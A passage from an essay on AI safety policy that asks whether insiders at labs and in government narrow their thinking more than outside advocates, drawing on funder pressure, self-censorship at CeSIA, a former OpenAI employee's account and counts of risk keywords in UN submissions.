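The outsiders' alternative also depends on untested assumptions. An international ban on superintelligence would need inspectors to find secret projects and governments willing to stop them, and both could fail in the same crisis. Uncertainty about defence in depth is therefore a reason to look for safeguards with different weaknesses, and perhaps to develop AI more cautiously. But it is a weak reason to refuse a safeguard that is easy to add, since even one that overlaps heavily with the others usually helps a little.

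### Outsiders have narrow habits too

Working inside can also add options. A researcher who has never worked in Congress might consider only two, creating a new AI agency or doing nothing. Booth's proposal to extend the housing finance regulator's powers is a smaller change than a new agency, and few AI researchers would have considered it.

Outsiders can also fall into what Levinthal and March call the failure trap. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly until people have practised using them. An organisation that drops each idea after its first failure may therefore keep searching without becoming good at anything. An advocacy group that launches a new campaign every few months could have this problem, and might benefit from working on one bill for years.

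Funders can narrow what outsiders work on. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour says ControlAI began with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, partly to get funding. When he later raised money for work on extinction risk, people repeatedly asked why he did not choose a less problematic project. He believes this pressure has steered a lot of money away from honest warnings, though he runs an organisation competing for that money.

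Segerie says that AI safety funders often treat a second group making the same argument as redundant, although officials may need to hear it from several people. This gives researchers a reason to look for something new to say. AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities in a February 2026 survey, but Segerie thinks research still brings more status. Even a desk researcher who goes years without meeting an official can quickly learn which topics funders and colleagues like.

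Peer pressure can narrow debate without any instruction from a funder. In *What just happened?* (2026), a writer on AI alignment recalls downvoting a critical post, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. The writer is now horrified at having been so "sycophantic".

### How thin the evidence is

The most direct account of narrowing inside a lab comes from an anonymous former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through research for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he says, because researchers don't want to spend months on something they may be unable to publish. If he is right, researchers drop ideas before anyone has rejected them. But this is one person's account of one company, and the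 researchers may have kept thinking about the projects they avoided.

Evidence from advocacy groups mostly concerns what they say in public. Segerie reports that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. On another occasion, about ten organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, although most of the organisations had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. Its staff clearly still held their beliefs, so this looks more like self-censorship than narrowing. Leaving a subject out of documents for years might make people think about it less, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

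Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. He found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Many of the organisations had probably never worried about an AI takeover, so the word's absence from their submissions is weak evidence about whether experience narrowed their views.

No study appears to have compared how many options embedded practitioners or desk researchers considered before and after several years of work, so the belief that insiders' thinking narrows more than outsiders' rests on a plausible theory and a few personal accounts. As with capture, any difference between the two groups could also be explained by who gets recruited.

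Organisations can still try to protect unusual ideas, because some ways of doing so take little effort. Levinthal and March think organisations are generally better at removing the penalty for failed experiments than at offering enormous rewards for successful ones. A Senate office could give each fellow a month to work on a bill that colleagues consider hopeless, and promise not to penalise them if it fails. At the end, the fellow would have to list whose agreement the bill would need and what each person would want in return. Most of those bills would fail, but the next fellow could start from the list.
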